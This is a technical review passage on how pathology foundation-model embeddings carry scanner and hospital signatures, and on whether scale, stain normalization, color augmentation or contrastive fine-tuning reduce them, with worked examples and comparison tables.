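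Evidence from older features suggests that embeddings are likely to carry scanner signatures. *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu, 2026) studied the thickness of the brain's outer layer in 818 people from 58 sites of an Alzheimer's disease study. After accounting for age, sex, diagnosis and a genetic risk factor, average thickness differed significantly between scanners in 92% of the small volumes examined, though with 2,108 images even small differences can be statistically significant. ComBat reduced this to less than 0.5%, partly because it is designed to align the averages across scanners.

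Each person in that study visited only one site, and each site used one scanner, so unrecorded differences between the participants may account for some of the 92%. A traveling-subject study avoids this problem by scanning the same people at several sites. Researchers would scan each person twice on one machine and once on another, then compare the distances between the embeddings. The distance between the two scans from the same machine measures variation from positioning and noise, and any consistent extra distance to the third scan comes from the change of machine. None of the MRI results above uses such data, so they show that embeddings reveal the site but provide weaker evidence about how much of that information comes from the scanner.

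## Whether larger models and datasets remove the signature

Most of the evidence on scale comes from pathology, where developers have trained encoders on about 6,000 to 3.1 million slides. Some of the largest encoders score well on robustness indices, but their embeddings may still carry the signature.

### Gone, subordinate or hidden

A site signature is *gone* if no classifier can predict the center from the embeddings of new patients. It is *subordinate* if the center still affects the distances between embeddings but biology affects them more. It is *hidden* if the center barely affects those distances but a trained classifier can still predict it.

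| Signature | Linear and nonlinear probes for the center | k-NN probe for the center | RI and CRoMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | at chance | at chance | favor biology |
| Subordinate | above chance | above chance | favor biology |
| Hidden | above chance | near chance | favor biology |

A high RI is compatible with all three, so probes are needed to tell them apart. A hidden signature does little harm in image search, which depends on distances, but it can still mislead a classifier trained on data in which center correlates with diagnosis. An experiment like Kömen and colleagues' would reveal this problem.

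Linear probes could identify the hospital from all 20 encoders in the June 2026 study, so none had lost the signature. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, k-NN probes also identified the center from every encoder on Camelyon, so the signature was not hidden there. The accuracy for Virchow2 was 0.957, but its median CRoMa was among the highest, so its signature is subordinate. In Kömen and colleagues' lung data, the signature was closer to hidden in Virchow, where k-NN recovered less of it than a linear probe did. The practical question is therefore whether scale makes the signature subordinate.

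### Evidence that scale helps

Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.692 between training data size and robustness across 20 encoders, taken from the preprint of the June 2026 study. This correlation leaves about half of the variation in robustness unexplained. If the 20 encoders were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.35 to 0.87, but they are not fully independent because several come from the same developers.

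The trend is even clearer in six public encoders that Li and colleagues selected for comparison with their own.

| Encoder | Training slides | RI on Camelyon | Average RI on three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.019 | 0.469 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.598 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.399 | 0.630 |
| UNI2-h | 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.757 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1 million | 0.645 | 0.814 |
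| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 0.861 |

The models rank in the same order by slide count as by RI. In a straight-line fit of average RI against the logarithm of slide count, RI rises by about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in slides.

Midnight-12k does not fit this line. Its developers trained it on only about 12,000 slides, for which the line predicts an average RI of 0.37, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports 0.759, about the same as UNI2-h. Training on TCGA may have helped Midnight-12k on two of the three datasets, but its RI on Camelyon, which contains no TCGA slides, was 0.478, well above UNI's and somewhat above Prov-GigaPath's. A fairly high RI evidently does not require a large training set.

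Encoders that learn from images and text also do well in some comparisons. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were among the top five by median CRoMa on all three tile datasets, while Virchow2 came first on Camelyon but fifth and seventh on the other two. This may be because captions usually describe the tissue and diagnosis rather than the stain, so matching images with captions favors biological features. However, training with text does not guarantee good results. MUSK, which also learned from images and text, had a median CRoMa of only 0.04 on Camelyon, and PLIP separated the two hospitals most strongly in the skin cancer study by Meseguer and colleagues.

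### Does variety matter more than volume?

*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* concludes that the diversity of the training data matters more than its volume. The paper measured how well encoders predicted biomarkers, tissue features and patient outcomes, but not how strongly their embeddings reflected the source hospital. Its supplementary tables measure the diversity of four training sets by Shannon entropy, which is higher when the data are spread more evenly over more categories. The training set for UNI scored 4.03, Virchow2 3.97, Virchow 3.31 and Prov-GigaPath 2.21.

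UNI has the most diverse training set by this measure but the lowest RI of the four on Camelyon, probably because the measure describes variety of tissue rather than of laboratories. UNI's entropy and evenness scores imply about 20 categories, which matches the number of major tissue types in its training data.

Large training sets have also seldom come from many laboratories. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, most leading encoders were trained on slides from one institution or a few health systems. The correlation with slide count is therefore little evidence of how adding more hospitals would affect the signature.

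Adding more hospitals to the training data may not remove the signature by itself. Self-supervised training rewards features that distinguish a tile from other tiles. If the slides come equally from four hospitals, recognizing the hospital rules out three quarters of the other tiles. With 40 hospitals it rules out 97.5%, so the signature becomes more useful for training unless augmentation disguises it. More hospitals could still help an encoder represent the same tissue similarly under different stains, which would make the signature secondary to tissue features.

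### Newer versions of the same encoder

Comparing encoders from the same developer avoids some of the differences between research groups. The table combines results for three such pairs. The original index and the center accuracy come from de Jong and colleagues, and the slide accuracy comes from Ebbert and Della Corte, who used nine prostate slides.

| Encoder | Training data | Original index | Accuracy for center | Accuracy for slide |
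|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 40 million tiles | 0.84 | 0.987 | 0.846 |
| Phikon-v2 | 460 million tiles | 0.74 | 0.993 | 0.850 |
| UNI | 100,000 slides | 0.88 | 0.956 | 0.846 |
| UNI2-h | 350,000 slides | 0.93 | 0.960 | 0.850 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million slides | 0.93 | 0.932 | 0.807 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides | 1.2 | 0.957 | 0.810 |

The index rose with more data in two pairs of models and fell in the third, from Phikon to Phikon-v2. That fall may be specific to the TCGA tiles in that test, because the two models have almost the same median CRoMa on Camelyon (−0.20 and −0.21).

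Linear probes for the center and the slide did not become less accurate in any pair, even when the index improved. In UNI2-h and Virchow2, biology gained influence over embedding distances, but a trained classifier could still find the signature just as easily. If slide recognition inflated the center accuracies, it would affect both models in a pair.

This pattern also explains why Kömen and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in 2024. Of the nine encoders they tested, the more recent ones, trained on more data, generally had stronger site signatures. They measured how well classifiers could predict the site, not how strong the site signal was relative to the biological signal. A better encoder may preserve more information about an image, including its stain. Many of the newer encoders also produce longer embeddings (1,280 numbers for Virchow, compared with 384 for HIPT), which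 gives a linear probe more directions to use.

None of the model pairs isolates the effect of data. Phikon-v2 has over three times as many parameters as Phikon and a different training method. Virchow and Virchow2 have the same architecture, but Virchow2's developers also changed the training method and used several magnifications.

### Diminishing returns from larger models

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve frozen pathology encoders, ranging from under 100 million to more than a billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to detect tumor in four datasets, then altered the test images in eleven ways, including noise, compression, blur and stain changes. For each strength of alteration, they searched for the version that most increased the classifier's error. The robustness score is the AUROC averaged over all strengths.

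The correlation between the number of parameters and this score ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across datasets. Scores improved from small to medium-sized encoders and then leveled off at around 300 to 600 million parameters. The billion-parameter encoders H-Optimus-0, H-Optimus-1 and Prov-GigaPath did no better than medium-sized ones.

In a second test, the team divided the embeddings of each class into five clusters, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so that the test images looked unlike the training images. Average AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.23, depending on the dataset. Its correlation with the number of parameters was 0.22. The team also reports a slight decline beyond 600 million parameters, but the confidence interval for the slope includes zero.

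These tests are only indirect evidence about site signatures. The clusters may separate kinds of tissue rather than hospitals, and a worst-case alteration is harsher than the usual difference between laboratories. Phikon-v2 and EXAONEPath were among the encoders most resistant to altered images, but de Jong and colleagues could predict the center from both with about 99% accuracy. Testing resistance to noise or blur is therefore a poor substitute for testing with images from real centers.

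Tests on data from real centers and scanners also give little evidence that larger models are more robust. On Camelyon, the smaller Hibou-B has a higher median CRoMa than Hibou-L (−0.09 against −0.44), and H0-mini has a higher median than the much larger H-Optimus-0 from which it was distilled (0.17 against 0.05). The models in each pair also differ in ways other than size. In the Stockholm study of rescanned breast cancer slides by Thiringer and colleagues, neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted robustness.

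### Encoders against general-purpose language models

Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, asked whether a model can match tissue across slides and hospitals. Each question in their MOSAIC benchmark has a reference tile and two candidates. One candidate has the same tissue class as the reference but comes from a different slide or hospital, while the other has a different class but comes from the same slide or hospital. An encoder chooses the candidate whose embedding is closer to the reference's. A multimodal language model receives all three tiles and an instruction to compare the biology and ignore the staining. Guessing would be right half the time.

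The table shows the highest accuracy among five pathology encoders and among six language models.

| Dataset | Match across | Best pathology encoder | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HER2ST (breast) | slides | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| CCTGS (colon) | slides | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| TIGER (breast) | slides | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| CAMELYON16 (lymph node) | hospitals | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| TCGA (lung) | hospitals | 0.44 | 0.59 |
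| BEETLE (breast) | hospitals | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The language models did better than the pathology encoders on most datasets, though the two were nearly tied on BEETLE. On TCGA, H-Optimus-0 was right only 18% of the time because it usually chose the tile from the reference's own hospital. The encoders can still recognize tissue. When all three tiles came from the same HER2ST slide, they did best, and Virchow2 was right 73.5% of the time.

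Zhang and colleagues found that encoders trained on more than 100 million tiles did no better across slides and hospitals than those trained on far fewer. They consider the learning objective a more likely cause of the failures than a shortage of data. But a comparison of only five pathology encoders could easily miss a moderate benefit of scale. Averaged over the six datasets, Virchow2, which was trained on the most slides, was the most accurate at 0.51. Midnight-12k, which was trained on very few, came second at 0.48, and H-Optimus-0 was last at 0.37.

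The comparison also does not show that language models have lost the signature. When the team tested the image encoder inside the language model Qwen3.5 on its own, using embedding distance, it was right 56% of the time on CAMELYON16, 41% on TCGA and 33% on BEETLE. The complete model scored 68%, 59% and 57%, so much of the advantage seems to come from how it compares the images. The instruction in the prompt also helps. When the prompt did not mention biology or staining, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.705 to 0.668 on CAMELYON16, still above the best encoder. A pathology encoder has no such instruction, but a classifier trained on its embeddings can learn to give the center little weight.

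### HERO and the choice of training tiles

Caris Life Sciences tried to make its encoder HERO more robust by controlling which tiles it was trained on. The training archive contained about 575,000 slides from one laboratory, digitized on three scanner platforms. The slides yielded 1.126 billion tiles, but some organs supplied far more tiles per slide than others. Female genital tract samples made up 7% of the slides and 27% of the tiles, while lung samples made up 18% of the slides and 10% of the tiles. Random sampling would have trained the encoder mostly on a few large or common kinds of tissue.

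Li and colleagues instead converted the tiles to embeddings with a frozen DINOv2 encoder and grouped them by visual similarity. They formed 100,000 small clusters from a sample of 48 million tiles, assigned all the tiles to these, and merged the clusters into 10,000 larger ones. Each large cluster c then contributed

q_c = min(n_c, L)

tiles, where n_c is the number of tiles in the cluster and L is a cap that makes the total 500 million. If three clusters had 100, 40 and 10 tiles and the target were 90, the cap would be 40, and the clusters would contribute 40, 40 and 10. Common patterns therefore lose tiles, and rare ones keep all of theirs.

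DINOv2 embeddings reflect the medical center as well as biology, so some clusters may group tiles by stain or scanner. Capping the largest clusters could then give unusual acquisition conditions more weight in training, as Li and colleagues suggest.

They trained an encoder with 1.1 billion parameters on the selected tiles, using methods similar to DINOv2 and randomly varying the amount of each dye. In a final stage called Gram anchoring, they compared the encoder with an earlier version of itself and penalized changes in how similar the parts of a tile were to one another. This stage raised the average RI from 0.881 to 0.892 but slightly lowered the accuracy of gene-expression prediction.

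HERO's RI of 0.892 exceeds Virchow2's 0.861, although Virchow2 was trained on more than five times as many slides. The line through the six public encoders predicts an RI of only about 0.74 for a model trained on as many slides as HERO. HERO scored highest on all three datasets, with 0.836 on Camelyon, 0.884 on TCGA and 0.956 on Tolkach-ESCA, but it beat Virchow2 by only 0.001 on Tolkach-ESCA.

As on PLISM, the developer tested only HERO and took the other scores from a leaderboard. HERO's average lead over Virchow2 is about 0.03, no larger than the differences that can arise when separate teams test the same encoder. The gap between HERO and the trend line is much larger and harder to explain by such differences.

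It is also unclear how much the selection of tiles contributed, because Li and colleagues did not train a version of HERO on randomly sampled tiles. They attribute the result to a combination of a diverse archive, the cluster quotas and a better training method, but they tested only Gram anchoring separately. Across the compared encoders, the rank correlation between slide count and average RI is about 0.89 even with HERO included, which contradicts their statement that slide count alone did not track robustness. HERO shows that an encoder can be robust with fewer slides, but this does not make the number of slides irrelevant.

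### What a controlled experiment would need

Encoders trained on more slides also tend to be newer and larger, and to use different augmentation and training methods. Twenty encoders are too few for any statistical adjustment to separate these factors reliably. For example, GenBio-PathFM was the only encoder in the CRoMa study that was undominated on all three tile datasets, meaning that no other encoder did at least as well on both median score and lowest-tenth mean and better on one of them. It has an unusual training objective, but the study does not attribute the result to that objective because the encoder's size and training data also differ.

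Overlap between training and test data can also make some comparisons between encoders unfair. Nine of the 20 encoders in the CRoMa study were trained on TCGA, and one, GPFM, on Camelyon. Overlap does not guarantee a good score, since GPFM's median on Camelyon was −0.10. In *DaX*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the 44 datasets in their benchmark separate from the 104,569 slides that trained their encoder. Those slides include TCGA, so PathoROB's TCGA datasets would not be an independent test of DaX.

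Comparing one encoder before and after retraining involves fewer differences than comparing separate encoders. A short retraining on PLISM raised Phikon-v2's average RI from 0.470 to 0.836 without adding to its original training slides. This shows that a small amount of suitable data can change how strongly embeddings reflect biology relative to medical center, but it does not isolate the effect of scale.

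To isolate the effect of dataset size, number of centers or model size, researchers would have to train new encoders that differ only in that factor. They could use archives of 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 slides, drawn from 1, 5 or 25 centers, with the same mix of organs and diagnoses. The architecture, augmentation and number of training steps would stay fixed. Training each of the nine combinations from three random starting points would take 27 runs. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report whose title gives $1,600 as the cost of training a competitive pathology encoder. At that price, the runs would cost about $43,000. A separate series could vary the number of parameters, and another could compare HERO's cluster quotas with random sampling from the same archive.

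The test slides would have to come from centers that supplied none of the training data. CRoMa should rise with archive size at a fixed number of centers if the number of slides matters, and with the number of centers at a fixed archive size if variety matters. Linear and nonlinear probes would show whether the signature was gone, and classifiers trained on data in which center and diagnosis are correlated would show whether a remaining signature could still cause errors.

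## Stain normalization and color augmentation

Stain normalization recolors an image to match a reference before the encoder processes it. Color augmentation randomly varies the colors of training images so that the network becomes less sensitive to color differences. Both methods predate foundation models and act mainly on color, which is only part of the site signature.

### Reinhard: matching color statistics

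The Reinhard method first converts the image from red, green and blue values to LAB, a color space in which equal numerical steps look about equally large to people. One channel is lightness, and the other two run from green to red and from blue to yellow. Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026), in *SemaNorm*, describe the rest of the method as matching each channel's mean and standard deviation to those of the reference:

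new value = (old value − mean) × (reference SD / SD) + reference mean.

Suppose an image has a mean lightness of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the reference has a mean of 70 with a standard deviation of 15. A pixel with a lightness of 50 is one standard deviation below the image's mean, so its new value is 70 − 15 = 55. The calculation uses no information about dyes or tissue.

### Macenko: separating the dyes

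The Macenko method estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains. Dye absorbs a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it, so its effects multiply. If one layer lets through a tenth of the light, two layers let through a hundredth. Taking the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition:

OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀).

OD is the optical density, I is the pixel's brightness in one color channel, and I₀ is the brightness of empty glass, usually 255. In this example, one layer has an optical density of 1, and two layers have an optical density of 2. *Quantification of histochemical staining* (2001) uses the same physical law to relate the amount of stain to optical density.

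The method then has four steps:

1. Convert every pixel to three optical densities and discard the nearly transparent pixels.
2. Treat each pixel as a point in three dimensions. Any mixture of two dyes lies on a plane, which singular value decomposition finds.
3. Find the two edges of the fan of points on this plane, ignoring a few extreme pixels. One edge gives the direction of nearly pure hematoxylin, and the other that of nearly pure eosin.
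4. Calculate the amount of each dye in every pixel, scale the amounts to match the reference, and recombine them using the reference's dye directions.

A purple pixel with red, green and blue values of 97, 50 and 122 has optical densities of 0.42, 0.71 and 0.32. If the hematoxylin direction is (0.6, 0.7, 0.4) and the eosin direction is (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), the pixel contains 0.5 units of hematoxylin and 0.4 of eosin. These amounts give the correct red density, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the same calculation gives the correct green and blue densities.

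Suppose strongly stained pixels contain 1.0 unit of hematoxylin and 0.8 units of eosin in this slide, and 1.6 and 0.6 units in the reference. The pixel's hematoxylin rises to 0.5 × 1.6/1.0 = 0.8 and its eosin falls to 0.4 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.3. If the reference has the same dye directions, the new optical densities are 0.57, 0.83 and 0.41, which convert back to a darker purple with RGB values of 69, 38 and 99.

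### Varying the stain during training

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, used a similar separation for augmentation. They split each training image into hematoxylin and eosin with fixed dye directions, changed each dye independently by a random amount, and converted the result back to RGB. The changes were up to about 5% in the light version and 20% in the strong one. In the example pixel, 20% more hematoxylin and 20% less eosin gives 89, 50 and 118, while the reverse gives a pinker 105, 49 and 127. The label stays the same, so relying on the exact shade does little to help the network.

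Stain normalization adjusts images toward one appearance, so every new slide must be processed before the network can use it. Color augmentation instead varies the colors of the training images to try to cover those of future hospitals, and adds no work after training.

Tellez and colleagues compared stain normalization and color augmentation by training 760 small networks on images from Radboud and testing them on nine external datasets. The table shows one of the most dramatic results, the AUROC for recognizing tumor in lymph node tiles from Utrecht.

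| Augmentation during training | No normalization | Macenko |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and mirroring | 0.406 | 0.902 |
| Also shape, noise, blur, brightness and contrast | 0.177 | 0.949 |
| Also light stain variation | 0.968 | 0.948 |

Without Macenko normalization or stain augmentation, the networks tended to rank normal tiles above tumor tiles. Either one largely fixed this, and combining them brought no further gain.

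Across all nine datasets, light stain augmentation without normalization ranked first. Macenko normalization did no better overall than converting the images to grayscale. Its effect also depended on the dataset. Adding it to light stain augmentation raised the AUROC from 0.895 to 0.927 on colorectal tissue from Heidelberg, but lowered the AUROC from 0.957 to 0.816 on one set of prostate slides.

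These networks were trained from scratch, so augmentation could shape everything they learned. A hospital that uses a frozen encoder can't change how the encoder responds to stain. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* notes that stain augmentation and normalization have less influence when researchers train only a classifier on existing embeddings. The hospital can still normalize its images, and several teams have tested how much this helps.

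### How much of the site signature disappears

Kömen and colleagues repeated their site-prediction experiment after normalizing every tile with each method. They used average statistics from 500 lung tiles as the reference, which avoids depending on a single unusual tile. Accuracy fell for every encoder and classifier, but for most encoders, linear probes were still more than 80% accurate on the five TCGA lung sites and more than 97% accurate on the two CAMELYON16 hospitals.

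Normalization reduced the accuracy of nearest-centroid and k-NN classifiers more than that of linear probes. Kömen and colleagues infer that normalization mainly affects the dominant parts of the signature and leaves subtler features in place. It may therefore help image search, which depends on distances, more than it helps trained classifiers.

*Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar partial effect in TCGA tiles. For breast cancer slides from 13 institutions, normalization lowered site-prediction accuracy from 67.5% to 50.0% with UNI, from 73.7% to 57.9% with Prov-GigaPath and from 56.3% to 47.1% with Virchow. For colon cancer slides from nine institutions, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with UNI and Prov-GigaPath but rose slightly with Virchow, from 53.7% to 54.9%.

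### What color correction leaves behind

Both classic methods apply the same formula to every pixel in an image, without considering neighboring pixels. They therefore don't sharpen blurred edges or remove the block edges left by JPEG compression. They can also increase noise. In the worked example, multiplying the amount of hematoxylin by 1.6 also multiplies any error in that amount by 1.6.

Normalization can lighten a thick section but cannot separate its overlapping nuclei. Tissue texture also depends on fixation and cutting, and it remains after recoloring. In Ebbert and Della Corte's prostate experiment, classifiers could still identify individual slides after conversion to grayscale, which supports this explanation.

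Some color differences can remain after stain normalization. Reinhard normalization matches only the mean and standard deviation of each color channel, so images from two hospitals can match on both and still have differently colored nuclei. The Macenko method assumes that two dyes account for all the color in an image, which is not true where there is blood or brown pigment.

### Effects on tumor classification

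Kömen and colleagues also normalized the tiles in their experiment where hospital and diagnosis were linked by design. Accuracy improved, especially when the link was strong or complete, but with a complete link it stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the embeddings made from text descriptions, repeated this test with newer encoders. Macenko normalization improved the encoders' results under confounding, but Reinhard normalization was less effective. When confounding was complete on CAMELYON16, several encoders still had an AUROC near zero after Reinhard normalization, which the team attributes to remaining color differences.

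Normalization has an unusually large error to correct in a deliberately confounded dataset. The same team also added Macenko normalization to its lung tumor test, where site and label were not deliberately linked. The table shows the resulting change in AUROC.

| Encoder | Change at the training sites | Change at a new site |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | +0.002 | +0.032 |
| Hibou-L | −0.011 | +0.020 |
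| Virchow2 | −0.004 | +0.015 |
| Prov-GigaPath | −0.001 | +0.011 |
| H-optimus-1 | −0.013 | −0.004 |
| Phikon-v2 | −0.017 | −0.010 |

Normalization helped four encoders at a new site and harmed two, but with only 30 slides, the differences between encoders could be due to chance. The average drop in performance between hospitals shrank from 0.047 to 0.029, so Zhang and colleagues are somewhat too negative in concluding that normalization did not substantially reduce it. However, two fifths of this improvement came from lower scores at the training sites, which does not help a new hospital. On CAMELYON16, where the encoders already scored at least 0.98 at a new hospital, no score changed by more than 0.005.

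Lin and colleagues found a much larger loss in one test. They trained classifiers to tell kidney cancer subtypes apart and tested them in three ways. The table shows accuracy before and after normalization.

| Training and test data | UNI | Prov-GigaPath | Virchow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several subtypes per training hospital, new test hospitals | 0.897 → 0.892 | 0.716 → 0.730 | 0.781 → 0.879 |
| One subtype per training hospital, new test hospitals | 0.816 → 0.826 | 0.690 → 0.691 | 0.801 → 0.820 |
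| One subtype per training hospital, link reversed in testing | 0.722 → 0.589 | 0.521 → 0.639 | 0.526 → 0.572 |

When the link was reversed, normalization lowered UNI's accuracy by 13 percentage points but improved results for the other two encoders. The drop is unlikely to come from removing a sign of disease. Kidney cancer subtypes do differ partly in how pale or pink their cells are, but UNI's accuracy barely changed in the other two tests. The classifier may have relied more on the remaining hospital differences once color was less useful. The result could also reflect variation between training runs, which the paper does not report.

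### Poor references and missing dyes

*A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* warns that stain normalization often depends on the choice of reference, and can overcorrect or create artifacts when staining or exposure is extreme. If the reference tile comes from a faded slide, for example, normalization fades the other slides to match and may hide faint differences between cells.

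Tissue composition causes a related problem for the Reinhard method. A tile of connective tissue has few nuclei and is mostly pink. If the reference image is full of nuclei, matching the average color makes the connective tissue more purple, even though it was stained normally.

The Macenko method can fail on the same tile because it always separates the color into two dyes. With almost no nuclei, one edge of the fan is just a slightly bluer pink, which the method treats as hematoxylin. If the strongest pixels contain 0.1 units of this supposed dye and the reference contains 1.0, the method multiplies the amount by ten, making a faint tint as strong as the stain of a nucleus.

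Even when both dyes are present, they can be hard to separate if their colors are similar. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* found angles of 5.1° to 23.6° between the two dye directions in the SurGen slides. A small error in optical density can cause an error up to 1/sin(angle) times as large in the estimated amount of dye. This factor is about 2.5 at the widest angle and 11 at the narrowest.

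That team reduced these problems by taking ten tiles from each slide that passed a quality check and using the median dye directions for the whole slide, so a tile without nuclei has little influence. In rare cases, dark-red blood or other colored artifacts still distorted the estimates, and they had to adjust the quality criteria by hand.

### Learned normalization and its cost

Neural networks can also learn to normalize images, and augmentation can supply their training data. Tellez and colleagues recolored images heavily and trained a network to restore the originals. Chattoraj and colleagues' SemaNorm works similarly, but it is also trained to keep the restored image's Phikon embedding close to the original's and to preserve a map of where the nuclei are.

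Chattoraj and colleagues tested their method, SemaNorm, by training a small network from scratch on tumor tiles from three CAMELYON17 hospitals. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, accuracy was 78.1% without normalization, 83.2% with Reinhard, 85.7% with Macenko and 91.6% with SemaNorm. They deliberately chose a network sensitive to stain, so these gains are a poor guide to how much normalization would help a pathology foundation model, and they did not test one on tumor classification.

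Chattoraj and colleagues measured how far normalization moves UNI's embeddings. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and normalized tiles was 0.931 for Reinhard, 0.952 for Macenko and 0.988 for SemaNorm. They interpret the lower values as a change in content as well as color. But a method that did nothing would score 1, so a lower score could reflect either damage or a useful correction.

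The test of nuclei has a similar weakness. Software matched only 88% of the nuclei to those in the original tiles after Macenko normalization, and 84% after Reinhard. Both methods recolor each pixel in place, so the nuclei cannot have moved. The software probably responded differently to the new colors. That would matter to a laboratory that counts nuclei automatically, but it does not show that the tissue structure changed.

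Normalization also has the drawback of being slow. Tellez and colleagues needed 111 minutes to normalize a slide of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels with the Macenko method and 26 minutes with their own network, though faster software and hardware could shorten this considerably. Chai and colleagues cite the computation required and practical difficulty as reasons why researchers now often leave slides unnormalized. A laboratory that normalizes its training slides also has to process every later slide with the same method and reference, or the classifier will receive colors it was not trained on.

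## Training encoders to ignore scanner and stain

Stain normalization changes the image, but developers can instead change the encoder's weights so that it produces similar embeddings for the same tissue whatever the scanner or stain. They usually fine-tune an existing foundation model, continuing its training briefly, which takes far less compute than training a new one.

### Pulling matched tiles together

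Training an encoder to ignore scanner and stain requires matched images, such as two scans of one slide. The training adjusts the encoder's weights to make the two embeddings in each pair more similar. But the encoder could make them identical by giving every image the same embedding. This failure, called collapse, would remove information about both disease and scanner.

A contrastive loss prevents collapse by also pushing different tissues apart. Each comparison involves a query tile and a set of candidate tiles. One candidate shows the same tissue as the query under another scanner or stain, and these two form the positive pair. The other candidates show different tissue, and each forms a negative pair with the query. For query i, a common loss called InfoNCE is

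loss = −log [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)],

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between query i and candidate j, candidate i is the true match, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the true match.

Suppose there are 900 candidates and τ is 0.07. If the true match has a similarity of 0.8 and the others have 0.3, the probability is 0.58 and the loss is 0.54. Raising the true match's similarity to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.16. If the encoder collapses, every similarity is 1, so the probability is 1/900 and the loss is 6.8.

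*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, published in November 2026, describes a method called SPECTRA. It uses PLISM, a dataset that combines 13 stains with seven scanners. Holding out two scanners and three stains for testing left 50 combinations for training. Each training step uses two of these combinations and 900 tissue locations. The query comes from one combination and all its candidates from the other.

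All the candidates share a scanner and stain, so recognizing these does not help the encoder find the match, just as in CT-FM's training on patches of a single scan. The loss also scales every embedding to length 1, so any part of that length that encodes the scanner or stain leaves less for distinguishing tissues.

SPECTRA freezes the original weights and trains *low-rank adapters*, small additions to the encoder's weight matrices. For a matrix W, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices A and B:

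W′ = W + AB.

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. A rank-32 adapter needs only 128,000, because A has 32 columns and B has 32 rows. The adapters had 2.7% to 4.4% as many parameters as the encoders. The team selected versions trained for only 100 to 200 steps, during which the encoder processed at most 360,000 tile images.

### Two fine-tuning studies

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv reported a fine-tuning method in July 2026. They applied it to ten pathology encoders, including Waiv's AquaViT. The Robustness Index (RI) rose for every encoder, and the mean increased from 0.72 to 0.87.

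About 70% of that gain came from Camelyon, where the mean RI rose from 0.52 to 0.81. RI leaves out many Camelyon tiles, but Mascaret, the fine-tuned Midnight-12k, also ranks first by CRoMa. The method worked less well for Phikon, whose RI on Camelyon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, so neighbors in its embedding space still mostly reflected the center.

Phikon-v2 changed much more. The team grouped its embeddings of Camelyon tiles with k-means, a clustering method that doesn't use labels. They compared the clusters with the known centers and tissue classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Fine-tuning lowered the index for center from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the index for tumor versus normal from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five Camelyon centers had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the effect carried over to new laboratories.

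The team also examined where in the network the invariance forms. They took embeddings from each transformer block of H-Optimus-0 and measured how well those embeddings matched tiles across the scanners in SCORPION, which contains five scans of each tissue sample. In the original encoder, matching became reliable only in the last few blocks. After fine-tuning, it reached the same quality about eight blocks earlier, and the final mean average precision rose from 0.91 to 0.99.

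Filiot and colleagues conclude that adjusting only the final embeddings can reduce the scanner effect but not remove it. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they tested one encoder and did not compare fine-tuning with such an adjustment. They also do not disclose the training images, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned encoder had been trained on images from SCORPION's scanners.

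The paper has no method section. It describes the fine-tuning as lightweight and label-free but, as the SPECTRA study points out, does not specify which loss the team used, how it built training pairs or which weights it changed. Others can test the fine-tuned versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k, which Waiv released, but without those details they cannot repeat the training or apply it to another encoder.

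SPECTRA, whose code is public, had similar results. Fine-tuning raised the average RI of each of the seven encoders by 0.05 to 0.37. The table compares the two methods on the five encoders that both teams used. The gene prediction score is the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity on HEST, a benchmark of nine cancer tasks.

| Encoder | RI, original | RI, Waiv | RI, SPECTRA | Genes, original | Genes, Waiv | Genes, SPECTRA |
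|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.375 | 0.394 | 0.391 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.395 | 0.417 | 0.412 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.409 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.424 |

Waiv's versions predicted gene activity slightly better than SPECTRA's for all five encoders. SPECTRA had the better RI on Phikon-v2, by 0.030, and Waiv's method had the better RI on the other four, by 0.001 to 0.016. The two teams' RI scores differed by up to 0.011 even for the unmodified encoders, and only the gaps for Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k are larger than that. SPECTRA's team also chose its final versions by RI, which gives them an advantage on RI but not on gene prediction.

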